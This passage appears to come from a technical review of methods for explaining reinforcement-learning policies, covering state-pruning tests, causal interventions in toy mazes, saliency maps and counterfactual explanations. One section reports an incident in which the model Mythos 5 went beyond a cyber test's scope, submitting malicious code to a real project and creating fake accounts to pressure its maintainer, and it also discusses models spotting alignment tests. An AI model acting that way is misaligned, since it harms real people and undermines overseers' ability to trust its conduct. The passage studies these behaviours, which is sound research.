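Counting steps also reveals the weakness of a naive ranking, which orders states by how often the agent visited them. When Pouget and colleagues pruned policies using this ranking, the policies recovered performance quickly as a function of states kept. They did much worse as a function of steps, because keeping the most visited states means following the original policy as often as possible.

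When a policy is barely better than random play, we learn little from finding that a pruned version is nearly as good. For example, the DemonAttack policy scores 133.5 on average and random play scores 91, so a pruned version that recovers 90% of the advantage regains about 38 of 42.5 points.

### The causal ranking and fault localisation tie

McNamee and Chockler used the pruning test to compare their causal score C with fault localisation in 20 MiniGrid environments, where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They used a random action as the default. Performance recovered at about the same rate with both rankings, and McNamee and Chockler acknowledge that theirs was no better overall. They describe the work as preliminary and argue that the causal score is still more direct and easier to interpret.

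The tie is weak evidence that causal scoring is unnecessary. Fault localisation also uses randomised experiments, so the comparison is between two ways of summarising experimental results, and we shouldn't expect a large difference.

The pruning test also can't detect many differences between rankings. In the corridor, Ochiai and C rank the two harmless decisions differently, but both put the lava decision first, so restoring one decision recovers the full reward under either ranking. The result depends only on which states are above each cut-off, so it isn't affected by the size of the scores or the order of decisions that don't matter.

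It would be more informative to compare the scores with the measured effect of replacing individual actions. In mazes this small, an analyst could measure that effect by returning the simulator to the same state many times. The comparison might show that C is more accurate, or that it needs more runs to reach the same accuracy.

### Replacing many actions to judge a score for one

C describes the effect of replacing a single action, but a pruned policy replaces many at once, which can give a different answer.

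Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and passes two keys on the way. The policy picks up both, and the default action picks up neither. Replacing only one pick-up still leaves the agent with a key, so both decisions have a C of zero and may end up at the bottom of the ranking. A pruned policy that replaces both never opens the door, so the ranking fails the test even though C is correct for each single replacement.

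Fault localisation handles this case a little better, because its runs replace several actions. With a mutation rate of 0.2, replacing one pick-up lowers the pass rate by 0.2, since the agent also misses the other key in a fifth of runs. But when pruning has removed both pick-ups, restoring either one raises the pass rate from 0 to 1. A fixed score per state cannot represent how a decision's importance changes as the analyst restores others.

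Restoring a decision can even lower performance. Pouget and colleagues point out that it may lead the agent to other important states where it still takes default actions. These drops don't appear in their graphs, which show the best performance achieved with at most a given share of states restored.

Levin and Chockler rank their groups of states by running a pruned policy that keeps only one group at a time and recording the reward it earns. In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, their groups recovered performance with clearly fewer states than fault localisation did. In Krull, one version of their method also needed the fewest steps of any method. Results elsewhere were mixed, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods on each policy.

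The Krull result suggests that combinations of decisions matter in that game. However, Levin and Chockler use the reward of pruned policies both to order their groups and to judge that order. This gives their method an advantage over single-state scores in this test, but the advantage may not carry over to other uses of a ranking.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes the joint approach further by training a second network to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The network learns to replace many actions while keeping the agent's expected total reward the same. Across ten games, the reward differed from the original by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at worst. A step counts as important if the network tends to keep the agent's action. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss important steps whose good and bad effects on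 the reward cancel out.

### Unfamiliar states

A random action can take the agent to a state it would never reach by following its own policy. The policy may have had little training there and may act badly. A fall in reward may therefore mean that the replaced decision was important, or that the policy could have recovered from the mistake with a little more training in such states.

Researchers who study image classifiers have the same problem when they test an explanation by deleting the parts of an image that it marks as important. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that accuracy may fall because the altered images look unlike the training data, rather than because they have lost useful information. It proposes training a new model on the altered images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that this method has a bias related to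 how blurry an explanation is. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) raises a similar objection to a standard test for language models, which keeps only the most important words of a text and so closely resembles pruning a policy.

The parallel with images is only partial. A half-deleted image may be unlike anything a camera would produce, but a state that follows a random action is a real state of the environment, and an agent that makes mistakes could reach it. A test of how well the policy copes with errors should include these states. Retraining is also a poor remedy for policies, because it would produce a different policy from the one under study.

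### Rare but vital decisions

The pruning test measures average reward, so a rare decision has little effect on the result, no matter how much depends on it. Suppose one in 20 corridor runs has a second pool of lava further on, with the same odds as the first. A pruned policy that keeps only the decision beside the first pool falls into the second pool in nine out of ten of those runs. It still earns 96% of the original reward, above the 90% mark.

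Ranking such a decision highly can even make a method look worse, because it uses up one of the states that the pruned policy may keep and adds almost nothing to the average. This is a serious flaw in the test for anyone who wants to find dangerous moments.

The reverse experiment replaces the highest-ranked decisions and measures how much performance drops. Cheng and colleagues find the stretch of a run that a method ranks as most important, make the agent act randomly during it, and then let the policy finish. On this test, their method identified important stretches better than three alternatives, including one based on the gap between the best and average Q-values. Grushin and colleagues object that such tests penalise a method for calling a harmless moment critical but mostly ignore the critical moments it misses. Pruning does penalise missed decisions if they come up often, so the two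 tests complement each other, but both can fail to penalise a method for missing a rare one.

Random replacements can also miss a state where only a specific error does harm. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, studied robot policies that learned from demonstrations of tasks such as stacking cubes and hammering nails. They trained an adversary to find small changes to the robot's actions that cause failure, and used it to score how vulnerable each state was. Applying the adversary's changes only in high-scoring states cut the success rate by 13 to 20 percentage points across four tasks. Random changes within the same size limit, in states chosen the same way, cut it by 0 to 3 points.

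### The replies from Pouget and colleagues

To address the worry about the default action, Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments with random actions as the default, and they report changes of at most 10% in most games. Measured by steps at the 90% mark, the change was that small in seven of the 15 environments that can be compared. In five of those seven, the pruned policy had already followed the original on more than 90% of steps, so it had little room to get worse. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, the pruned policy no longer reached the 90% mark at all. In Breakout, the share of steps on which it followed the original rose from 54% to 95%. Measured by states, however, their ranking still beats a random order with the new default.

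Pouget and colleagues suggest a better state abstraction for the games that never recovered. They tried one in Breakout, replacing the shrunken screen image with the coordinates of the ball and paddle. The pruned policy then needed 40% of states instead of 10%, but followed the original on 41% of steps instead of 54%. The state percentages are not comparable, since the new abstraction divides the game into a different set of states, but the step percentages show an improvement. However, Breakout had already passed the 90% mark, and they didn't try a specialised abstraction in any of the six games that failed.

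They also present the rankings and pruned policies as aids to understanding, but did not test them on people. They say a user study was beyond the scope of the paper, and cite a large study in which programmers benefited from fault-localisation tools, even mediocre ones. That makes the idea plausible, but a programmer can read and correct a suspicious line of code, whereas a person shown an important game state still has to work out why a neural network chose its action there.

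Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants videos of a game in which four methods had highlighted the critical moments, and asked which method's highlights best matched their intuition. *StateMask* was chosen by 71% of participants for a nearly optimal agent and by 59% for a weaker one. However, an explanation can match viewers' intuition without helping them predict the agent's behaviour or find its mistakes.

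## Changing the environment to find out what a policy responds to

A ranking shows which decisions affect the reward, but the policy may still base an important decision on the wrong cue. To find out what a policy responds to, an analyst changes something in its environment, without overriding its actions, and records whether its behaviour changes.

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind set out this approach in six small experiments. Most of the experiments involve two agents that do about equally well in ordinary runs, but for different reasons.

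### From a hypothesis to a query

In these experiments, the analyst does not know how the agents were trained and does not look inside their networks. The analyst starts by putting an agent into a test environment, trying a few changes and forming a hypothesis, such as that the agent heads for the reward. The analyst then picks a few variables that can express the hypothesis and builds a causal model that leaves out everything else about the agent and its surroundings.

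To estimate the probabilities, the analyst runs the agent in the simulator, typically a thousand times, intervenes where the hypothesis calls for it, and counts the outcomes. Finally, the analyst queries the model, for example for the probability that the agent turns left if someone places the reward on the left, and can check the answer with new runs.

Déletang and colleagues estimate each probability as if they had observed one extra run of each possible outcome. An agent that succeeded in all of 250 runs would therefore get 251/252, or 0.996, instead of 1. This value recurs throughout their results and probably means that the agent never failed.

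### The pill and the floor

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. The run finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is grass or sand, and in the ordinary mazes each type of floor always goes with the same pill location. Agent A trained only on these mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill location.

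In ordinary mazes, both agents go to the pill about 99% of the time. These runs fit the hypothesis that both look for the pill and the hypothesis that both follow the floor, though somebody who only watched the agents would probably conclude the first.

This ambiguity comes from a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. Here the process that builds the mazes is the confounder, because it sets both the floor and the pill's location. The confounder in the shop with the stocking errors affected the manager's action and the profit, whereas this one affects two things the agent can see, and the agent may be using either one.

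To separate the effect of the pill's position from that of the floor, the analysts picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, then randomly chose whether to move the pill to the other arm, leaving the floor unchanged. In a second set of runs, they randomized the floor instead.

| Query | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, ordinary mazes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
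| Goes left when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes to the side that goes with the floor the analyst sets (left, right) | 0.996, 0.987 | 0.515, 0.497 |

Agent A follows the floor. Once the pill moves independently of the floor, the floor indicates the pill's location only about half the time, so agent A finds the pill about half the time. Agent B follows the pill regardless of the floor.

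The arithmetic behind the first two rows differs in one factor. With T for the end the agent reaches, R for the pill's location and F for the floor:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Both sums run over the two floors. In ordinary mazes a left-hand pill always comes with the same floor, so the first sum counts only that floor. The second sum, the adjustment formula, weights each floor by how often it occurs overall. An observer could not have used this formula on any number of ordinary runs, because it requires knowing what agent A does when the pill is on the left and the floor is the other type, and ordinary mazes never contain that combination.

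Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but only the second set of runs showed that the floor was the cue. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the cue can be much harder than ruling one out. The floor was easy to spot in their maze, whereas a richer environment may contain hundreds of features that vary with the reward.

### A push to the opposite wall

In the next maze, a tile at the start shows which end holds the reward. The agent then walks up a wide corridor, seeing only one tile around itself, so it can't see the cue when it has to turn. Of the two agents tested, only one has a memory layer in its network. Both finish at the correct end at least 97% of the time, which might suggest that both remember the cue.

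The analysts suspected that an agent could use its position instead of memory, by walking to one wall when it saw the cue and later turning towards the wall beside it. In ordinary runs, each agent is on the side that matches the cue at least 98% of the time, so position and memory would lead to the same turn.

They therefore let each agent see the cue and walk most of the way, then pushed the agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with the memory layer still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without that layer, the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other.

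The push shows whether an agent uses the wall or a memory of the tile when the two conflict. An agent that fails this test may still have memory. Even an agent with a memory layer could have learned the same shortcut, since following a wall is easier than remembering a tile.

### A reward in a new place

The third experiment tests how well a skill generalises. Two agents learned to collect a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with the reward placed anywhere in the room, and agent B trained with it only in the southern quarter. When the reward is in the southern quarter, A succeeds with probability 0.988 and B with probability 0.965, so both seem to have learned the task.

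When the analysts moved the reward around the room, agent A's success stayed above 0.98 everywhere. Agent B's was 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Reporting only agent B's average over the four quarters, 0.61, would hide how badly it does in the north.

Déletang and colleagues attribute the decline to distance from the southern quarter. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because east and west are equally far from the south but differ by 20 percentage points. Dividing the room more finely might show what else matters, but each new square would need its own runs, and success in the squares tested would not guarantee success in the rest.

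### Finding the leader

Unlike in the earlier examples, the analyst in the "mimic" experiment does not know in advance which variable is the cause and which is the effect. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and chooses at random, and the other copies the leader's step, except that it acts at random 10% of the time.

Watching the two doesn't show which one leads, because they usually step the same way whichever one leads, and neither moves first. If the analyst starts with even odds, the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 whether their steps match or not.

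The analyst can break the tie by forcing red to step left. If blue is the leader, it pays no attention to red and steps left with probability 0.5. If red is the leader, blue copies it with some high probability q. Because the two hypotheses began with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(blue leads | red forced left, blue steps left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + q)

P(blue leads | red forced left, blue steps right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1 − q)

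The published answers, 0.361 and 0.823, correspond to a q of about 0.89. The description implies a q of 0.95, because an imitator that acts at random 10% of the time should still match by luck on half of its random steps. The answers would then be 0.34 and 0.91. With either value, if blue fails to follow, it is probably the leader.

One trial is fairly weak evidence, but repeated trials give stronger evidence. With q at 0.89, if blue copied all ten of ten forced steps, the probability that blue is the leader would fall to 0.003.

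### The key and the door

The last experiment tests whether a door's state affects the outcome through the agent's decision to take a key. A reward lies behind the door, which is open or closed at random, and the key in the room opens it. Agent A trained with open and closed doors, while Agent B trained only with closed doors and collects the key every time. Both succeed in at least about 98% of runs.

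When the analyst decides whether agent A takes the key, taking it raises the probability of success from 0.497 to 0.979. In ordinary runs the key looks useless, since agent A succeeds with probability 0.974 when it takes the key and 0.989 when it doesn't. This is another case of confounding, because agent A rarely leaves the key behind unless the door is already open.

The other link runs from the door to the key. Agent A takes the key with probability 0.998 if the analyst closes the door and 0.513 if the analyst opens it. For agent B the figures are 0.998 and 0.996. Déletang and colleagues combine the links through a pair of weighted averages, but their calculation simplifies to a product:

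Agent A: (0.998 − 0.513) × (0.979 − 0.497) = 0.234

Agent B: (0.998 − 0.996) × (0.993 − 0.334) = 0.001

So agent A's decision about the key depends on whether the door is closed, and agent B's does not. The formula for the path effect uses the key's average effect over both kinds of door. The key is essential at a closed door and presumably worthless at an open one, so the path effect is close to 0.5 for closed doors and close to zero for open ones, and 0.234 is roughly the average of the two. It does not measure how much closing the door changes agent A's success, which is 0.995 with open doors and 0.960 with closed ones.

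### What the analyst has to supply

Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, because the analyst has to think of the right hypothesis and a suitable experiment. They did not see how to automate this work. It was easier in their own experiments than in real cases, because they had trained most of the agents to differ in a particular way. Their results therefore confirm that the method can recover a known answer, but not how often it would find an unknown one.

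Their remaining experiment shows how much the result can depend on the list of hypotheses. An unknown agent enters one of two rooms, each containing a red and a green reward, and picks the red one. The analysts want to know the probability that it would also have picked red if the gate to the other room had opened instead. They can't rerun this agent, so they train two reference agents, one that collects red rewards and one that collects green, and assume that the unknown agent is equally likely to be of either type. The resulting probability is 0.992, but it depends on there being only two types. The list leaves out an agent that simply takes the reward on a certain side, which would have taken green if the colours were arranged differently in the other room.

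The published results also don't include margins of error. This hardly matters for the large differences, such as 0.536 against 0.996, but it matters more for rare events. An agent that never fails in 250 runs could still have a true failure rate of just over 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate that agent B succeeds in 44.5% of ordinary runs in which it leaves the key behind is also very uncertain, because the agent leaves the key behind in less than 1% of runs.

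### Replaying an incident with edited notes

Déletang and colleagues expected their method to work for language models too, and thought that finding the right hypotheses and interventions might be the bigger challenge. A 2026 investigation supports this.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model in Anthropic's Claude family, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran with internet access deliberately on and without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which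 the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

During that run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it may have attacked because it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. If so, information that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

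Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with a replay. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before the model was due to submit its code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach the internet.

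In every version, the investigators first replaced wording that described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels. They stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and unconnected to it, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that an attack would have consequences for real people, and, in one clarification, that the attack would not help the model reach the data.

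The attack rate did not fall with all 16 clarifications in place. The model continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, so a small drop is possible. The clarifications may also have weakened the model's tendency to attack, but not enough to change the count. But they did not have the effect the hypothesis predicted.

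The investigators then added a section to the summary that described the maintainer as real and out of scope and ordered the model not to attack. The model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The other 22 runs show that the model was using its summary, so the 16 clarifications did not fail merely because it ignored edited text. The order probably made most of the difference, since the model already had the facts.

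Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point with different models, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack.

### What a model is told and what it believes

Editing the summary is an intervention on a text. The hypothesis was that the text affects the model's belief about the maintainer, and that this belief affects the attack. "Belief" here can mean any internal state that represents the maintainer as real or simulated and influences what the model does. The investigators set the text and recorded the attack, but they could not directly observe the belief.

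As in the key-and-door calculation, if the text affects the attack only through the belief, the effect of the edit is roughly the text's effect on the belief multiplied by the belief's effect on the attack, so it is about zero if either is zero. If the edit doesn't change the attack rate, the text may not have changed the belief, which would be a mistake about the facts, or the model may have changed its belief and attacked anyway, which would be a disregard for them. The attack rate alone can't distinguish the two.

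Text may change a model's beliefs only slightly, even if the model reasons carefully. Suppose a model gives even odds that the maintainer is real. It expects to find notes describing the maintainer as real in 90% of cases where that is true, and in 80% of cases where the maintainer is part of a realistic exercise. By Bayes' rule, the notes raise the probability that the maintainer is real only from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. In the replay, a model that suspected a simulation would have been right. Mythos 5 suggested in only 9% of replays that the responses to its commands might be simulated, but the investigators left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis because it did so too often.

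To learn more about the middle of the chain, Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model directly, starting from the same edited summaries. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The edits therefore changed its answers but not its conduct. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would cause harm. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models.

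This makes it less likely that the edits had no effect on the model's beliefs. But the model's answer may not reflect the state that guides it during the task. The question prompts the model to consider whether the maintainer is real, which it may never do while working. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

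As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The investigators had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen in these runs. It judged that the new evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards one in just one run. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers commonly keep such files. The investigators catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

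Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the pull towards completing the task shapes what the model concludes. If so, the original hypothesis reverses cause and effect. The evidence fits this reading but doesn't establish it. Testing it as directly as in the corridor would require randomly assigning the model to attack or hold back, then comparing its answers.

In July 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude models in three incidents appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on what the models said. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence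 was unambiguous. So evidence that the environment is real can affect this model's actions if it is strong enough. Analyses of the network's internal activity weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

In another of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the task. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. An analyst who had edited only the evidence about whether the target was real would have missed this effect, just as moving the pill could not reveal that agent A was following the floor.

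Confounding also complicates the comparison between older and newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also recognised far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as their developers intend. The investigators therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. To separate the effect of alignment from that of recognising the test, an analyst would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task and the potential harm the same.

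## Explaining single decisions, and whether the explanations help people

Moving the pill in the maze showed which cue an agent follows over many runs. But people often want to know why an agent took one particular action. An analyst can change part of what the agent observed at that moment and check whether the policy still picks the same action. The changed part may be a patch of pixels, a whole image or a named feature such as a taxi's position.

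### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Another is to blur one small region at a time and record how much the output changes. A third is to paint over a whole object, such as an enemy, and record the change in Q-values.

All of these methods measure the network's sensitivity to its input, but researchers often infer more than that from the maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed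 a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what observation could prove this false.

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues changed the game state instead of the pixels, using Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which an analyst can set the position of each object. Blurring a patch may produce an image that never occurs in the game, whereas moving an enemy produces an ordinary game state. If a map highlights a tunnel because the agent recognises tunnels, the highlighting should move with the tunnel.

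They tested three claims:

- **The agent aims at tunnels.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball get behind them. The map strongly highlighted the tunnel. When the analysts shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not mirror the map. The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and did not support the general claim.
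- **The agent uses the displayed score as a guide.** In Amidar, the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the score almost as strongly as the player. The analysts reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, but the map looked much the same throughout.
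- **The agent watches for nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed to be more salient when they were close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play there was no consistent link. One of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when close and another slightly more salient when far away. When the analysts moved the enemies themselves, distance had almost no effect on saliency.

The tests supported only the claim about the score, and only partly. The agent's play depends on the score display, but the agent may not use the score to find its way, since an unfamiliar number might disrupt the network. The other two results show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, but the claims could still be true, because the analysts measured highlighting in those tests, not where the agent sent the ball or whether it avoided enemies.

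Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them. In a later study cited in *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), participants tried to work out the strategies of several agents. Adding saliency maps to the agents' most important moments helped participants no more than showing those moments alone.

### Generating an image that would change the action

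*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to generate complete Atari game images as counterfactual explanations. One network compresses the game image into a short code and is trained to leave out anything that reveals the agent's action. A second network redraws the image from this code and the agent's action probabilities. The analyst then changes the probabilities to favour another action and redraws the image. Ideally, this changes only the parts of the image that are relevant to the action.

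In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. The generated image is missing an enemy, and the explanation is that the agent would have moved right without that enemy there.

An analyst can check this by giving the image to the agent. When Huber and colleagues did so for five agents, the images from the earlier method produced the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. Their own method, which trains a network to turn images that lead to one action into images that lead to another, succeeded in 46% to 70% of cases. The test may be slightly harsh, because these agents take four successive frames as input and the analysts filled all four with the same generated image, which removes any sign of movement. Even so, most of the earlier method's explanations were wrong about what the agent would do.

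A generated image can also show a state that can't occur in the game. Saulières reproduces one that is supposed to show when Ms Pac-Man would move left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from it.

The same check is necessary when a language model writes the altered state or the program that produces it. The text may sound convincing even if it misdescribes the change the program made or how the policy responds. The analyst should therefore run the policy on the altered state and report the action it takes.

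### Finding the smallest change in a gridworld

When the state consists of a few named features, an exact search can replace the image generator. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the connected region of similar states in which the policy keeps the same action, and for the smallest changes to the state that flip the action. The method only needs to be able to query a deterministic policy for its action in any state.

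One of their examples is Taxi, a game on a 5-by-5 grid in which a taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. The state's four features are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the number of squares between the taxi's positions, plus 1 if the passenger's location differs and another 1 if the destination differs.

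Suppose the taxi and the passenger are both at the corner square R, and the destination is square Y. The trained policy picks up the passenger. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. List all states at a distance of 1. The taxi could be one square away, the passenger could be somewhere else, or the destination could be different.
2. Ask the policy what it would do in each of these states.
3. If it would still pick up the passenger, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours on the list.
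4. If it would do something else, record the state as a flip and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, then keep the flips closest to the original state.

The region contains only three states, which differ only in the destination, presumably one for each destination other than R, where the passenger already is. Moving the taxi one square, or moving the passenger to another marked square, makes the policy drive instead. The explanation is that the policy picks up the passenger because the taxi and passenger are in the same place, regardless of where the passenger is going.

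The search can't miss a smaller change as long as every combination of features is a valid state. If the nearest flip is at distance 3, the policy keeps its action in every state at distance 1 or 2, so the search passes through those states and reaches the flip.

The size of the region is harder to interpret. In the same state, an untrained policy tried to drive north into a wall, and its region had nine states. In another state, where the taxi had to drive to a distant passenger, a half-trained policy went the wrong way and had a region of one state. The fully trained policy drove south and had a region of 125 states, a quarter of all states in the game. Training therefore shrank the region for a pick-up and enlarged it for driving. Both changes make sense only to somebody who already knows what the taxi should do.

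Elashkin and Grumberg are less careful about an agent in a small MiniGrid room. Its decision to move forward had a region of only two states, and they call the decision brittle. It might be, but a small region could also mean that turning is the right choice in the neighbouring positions. An analyst would have to check whether the actions in those positions are good, for example by estimating their Q-values.

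The exact search becomes slow when the region is large. A shorter version stops once it has found all the nearest flips, but doesn't map the whole region. The method also depends on how the analyst divides the state into features. If the features are raw pixels, the smallest change may mean nothing to a person.

A small change in features can also be hard to bring about. For example, two states may differ only in which side of a wall the agent is on. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) therefore search through sequences of actions from the current state. They prefer short sequences that the agent would be likely to take and that reliably lead to a state where it chooses the action in question. In two small grid games, every explanation they found changed the action as intended, compared with 58% and 46% for the method of Huber and colleagues, which was built for images. However, the search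 found no explanation for about a quarter of requests in one game and a fifth in the other, mostly because a trained agent would never choose the requested action.

A reachable state is more useful to somebody who wants to know what to do next, but an analyst who wants to know what a policy responds to may need an unreachable one. For example, combinations of floor and pill that never occurred in ordinary mazes revealed which cue the agent was following.

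### Learned causal models

Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can be unrealistic if the features affect each other. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a policy that decides how much to irrigate a crop based on humidity, crop weight and sunlight. Humidity affects the decision both directly and through its effect on crop weight.

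Their method starts from a graph of which features affect which, supplied by the analyst or by a separate algorithm. It learns an equation for each arrow's effect from past runs, assuming that the noise is simply added to each equation's result. To score a feature, it recovers the noise in the current situation, raises the feature by a small amount δ, and recomputes everything that depends on it:

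importance = |new action − original action| / δ

Suppose the policy reduces irrigation by 2 units for each unit of humidity and increases it by 1 for each unit of crop weight, and each unit of humidity adds half a unit of crop weight. If the analyst raises humidity by one unit and holds crop weight fixed, irrigation falls by 2. If the analyst lets crop weight respond, irrigation falls by only 1.5, so humidity scores 1.5.

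Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their score includes indirect effects. This helps in predicting how a change in humidity would affect irrigation, but it means the score describes the policy and the field together. Humidity would still score 0.5 if the policy ignored it completely, because humidity affects the crop. An analyst who wants to know which inputs the network uses should hold the other features fixed.

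When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a small change in a feature often leaves the action the same, so the score is zero even if the feature matters. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second score based on the change in Q-value. They acknowledge that this score can be high for a feature that doesn't affect the action. For example, pests reduce the expected harvest, and so the Q-value, but may not affect how much the policy irrigates.

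Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, use a causal model to answer questions about an agent's actions in words. A person draws the graph and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect, and a program learns the equations from the agent's experience. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program finds that the agent has one depot but the model recommends three. It answers that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

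This answer explains what a depot is good for and assumes that the agent built it for that reason, without testing what the network responded to. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used their models to predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% to 86% in five other tasks.

### Experiments on people

An accurate explanation may still be useless to the reader, so several of these groups tested their explanations on people. Two other studies tested videos of what an agent does after a change.

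*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) forces a simulated car to take its second-best action once, then lets the agent drive for a few more steps. It shows the result alongside what the agent would normally have done. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate policy to steer an agent to unusual places in a maze, then shows how the agent behaves from there.

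| Study | People analysed | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | Predict the agent's next action in StarCraft II | Video alone, or a simpler explanation of which variables an action affects |
| Olson and colleagues | 60 | Find which of two Space Invaders agents has a fault | Answers before the explanation, and explanations made of real game images |
| Frost and colleagues | 30 and 57 | Recognise an agent's behaviour in a new room, or predict whether it will succeed | Videos of random runs or of critical states |
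| Huber and colleagues | 81 | Identify what matters to three Pacman agents, and choose between them | No explanation, or images from the earlier method |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | 121 | Predict actions in a grid game, and choose between two agents | Explanations from the method of Huber and colleagues |
| Amitai and colleagues | 115 and 49 | Judge which rewards a driving agent cares about more | Summary videos, or charts that split the Q-value by type of reward |

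### Predicting and understanding the agent

In the StarCraft II study, participants predicted the agent's next action in eight clips. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. They averaged 10.9 out of 16 with causal explanations, 9.0 with the simpler explanations and 8.5 with video alone. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so the people who only watched the video had learned very little. Participants given a more detailed version of the causal explanation averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than video alone.

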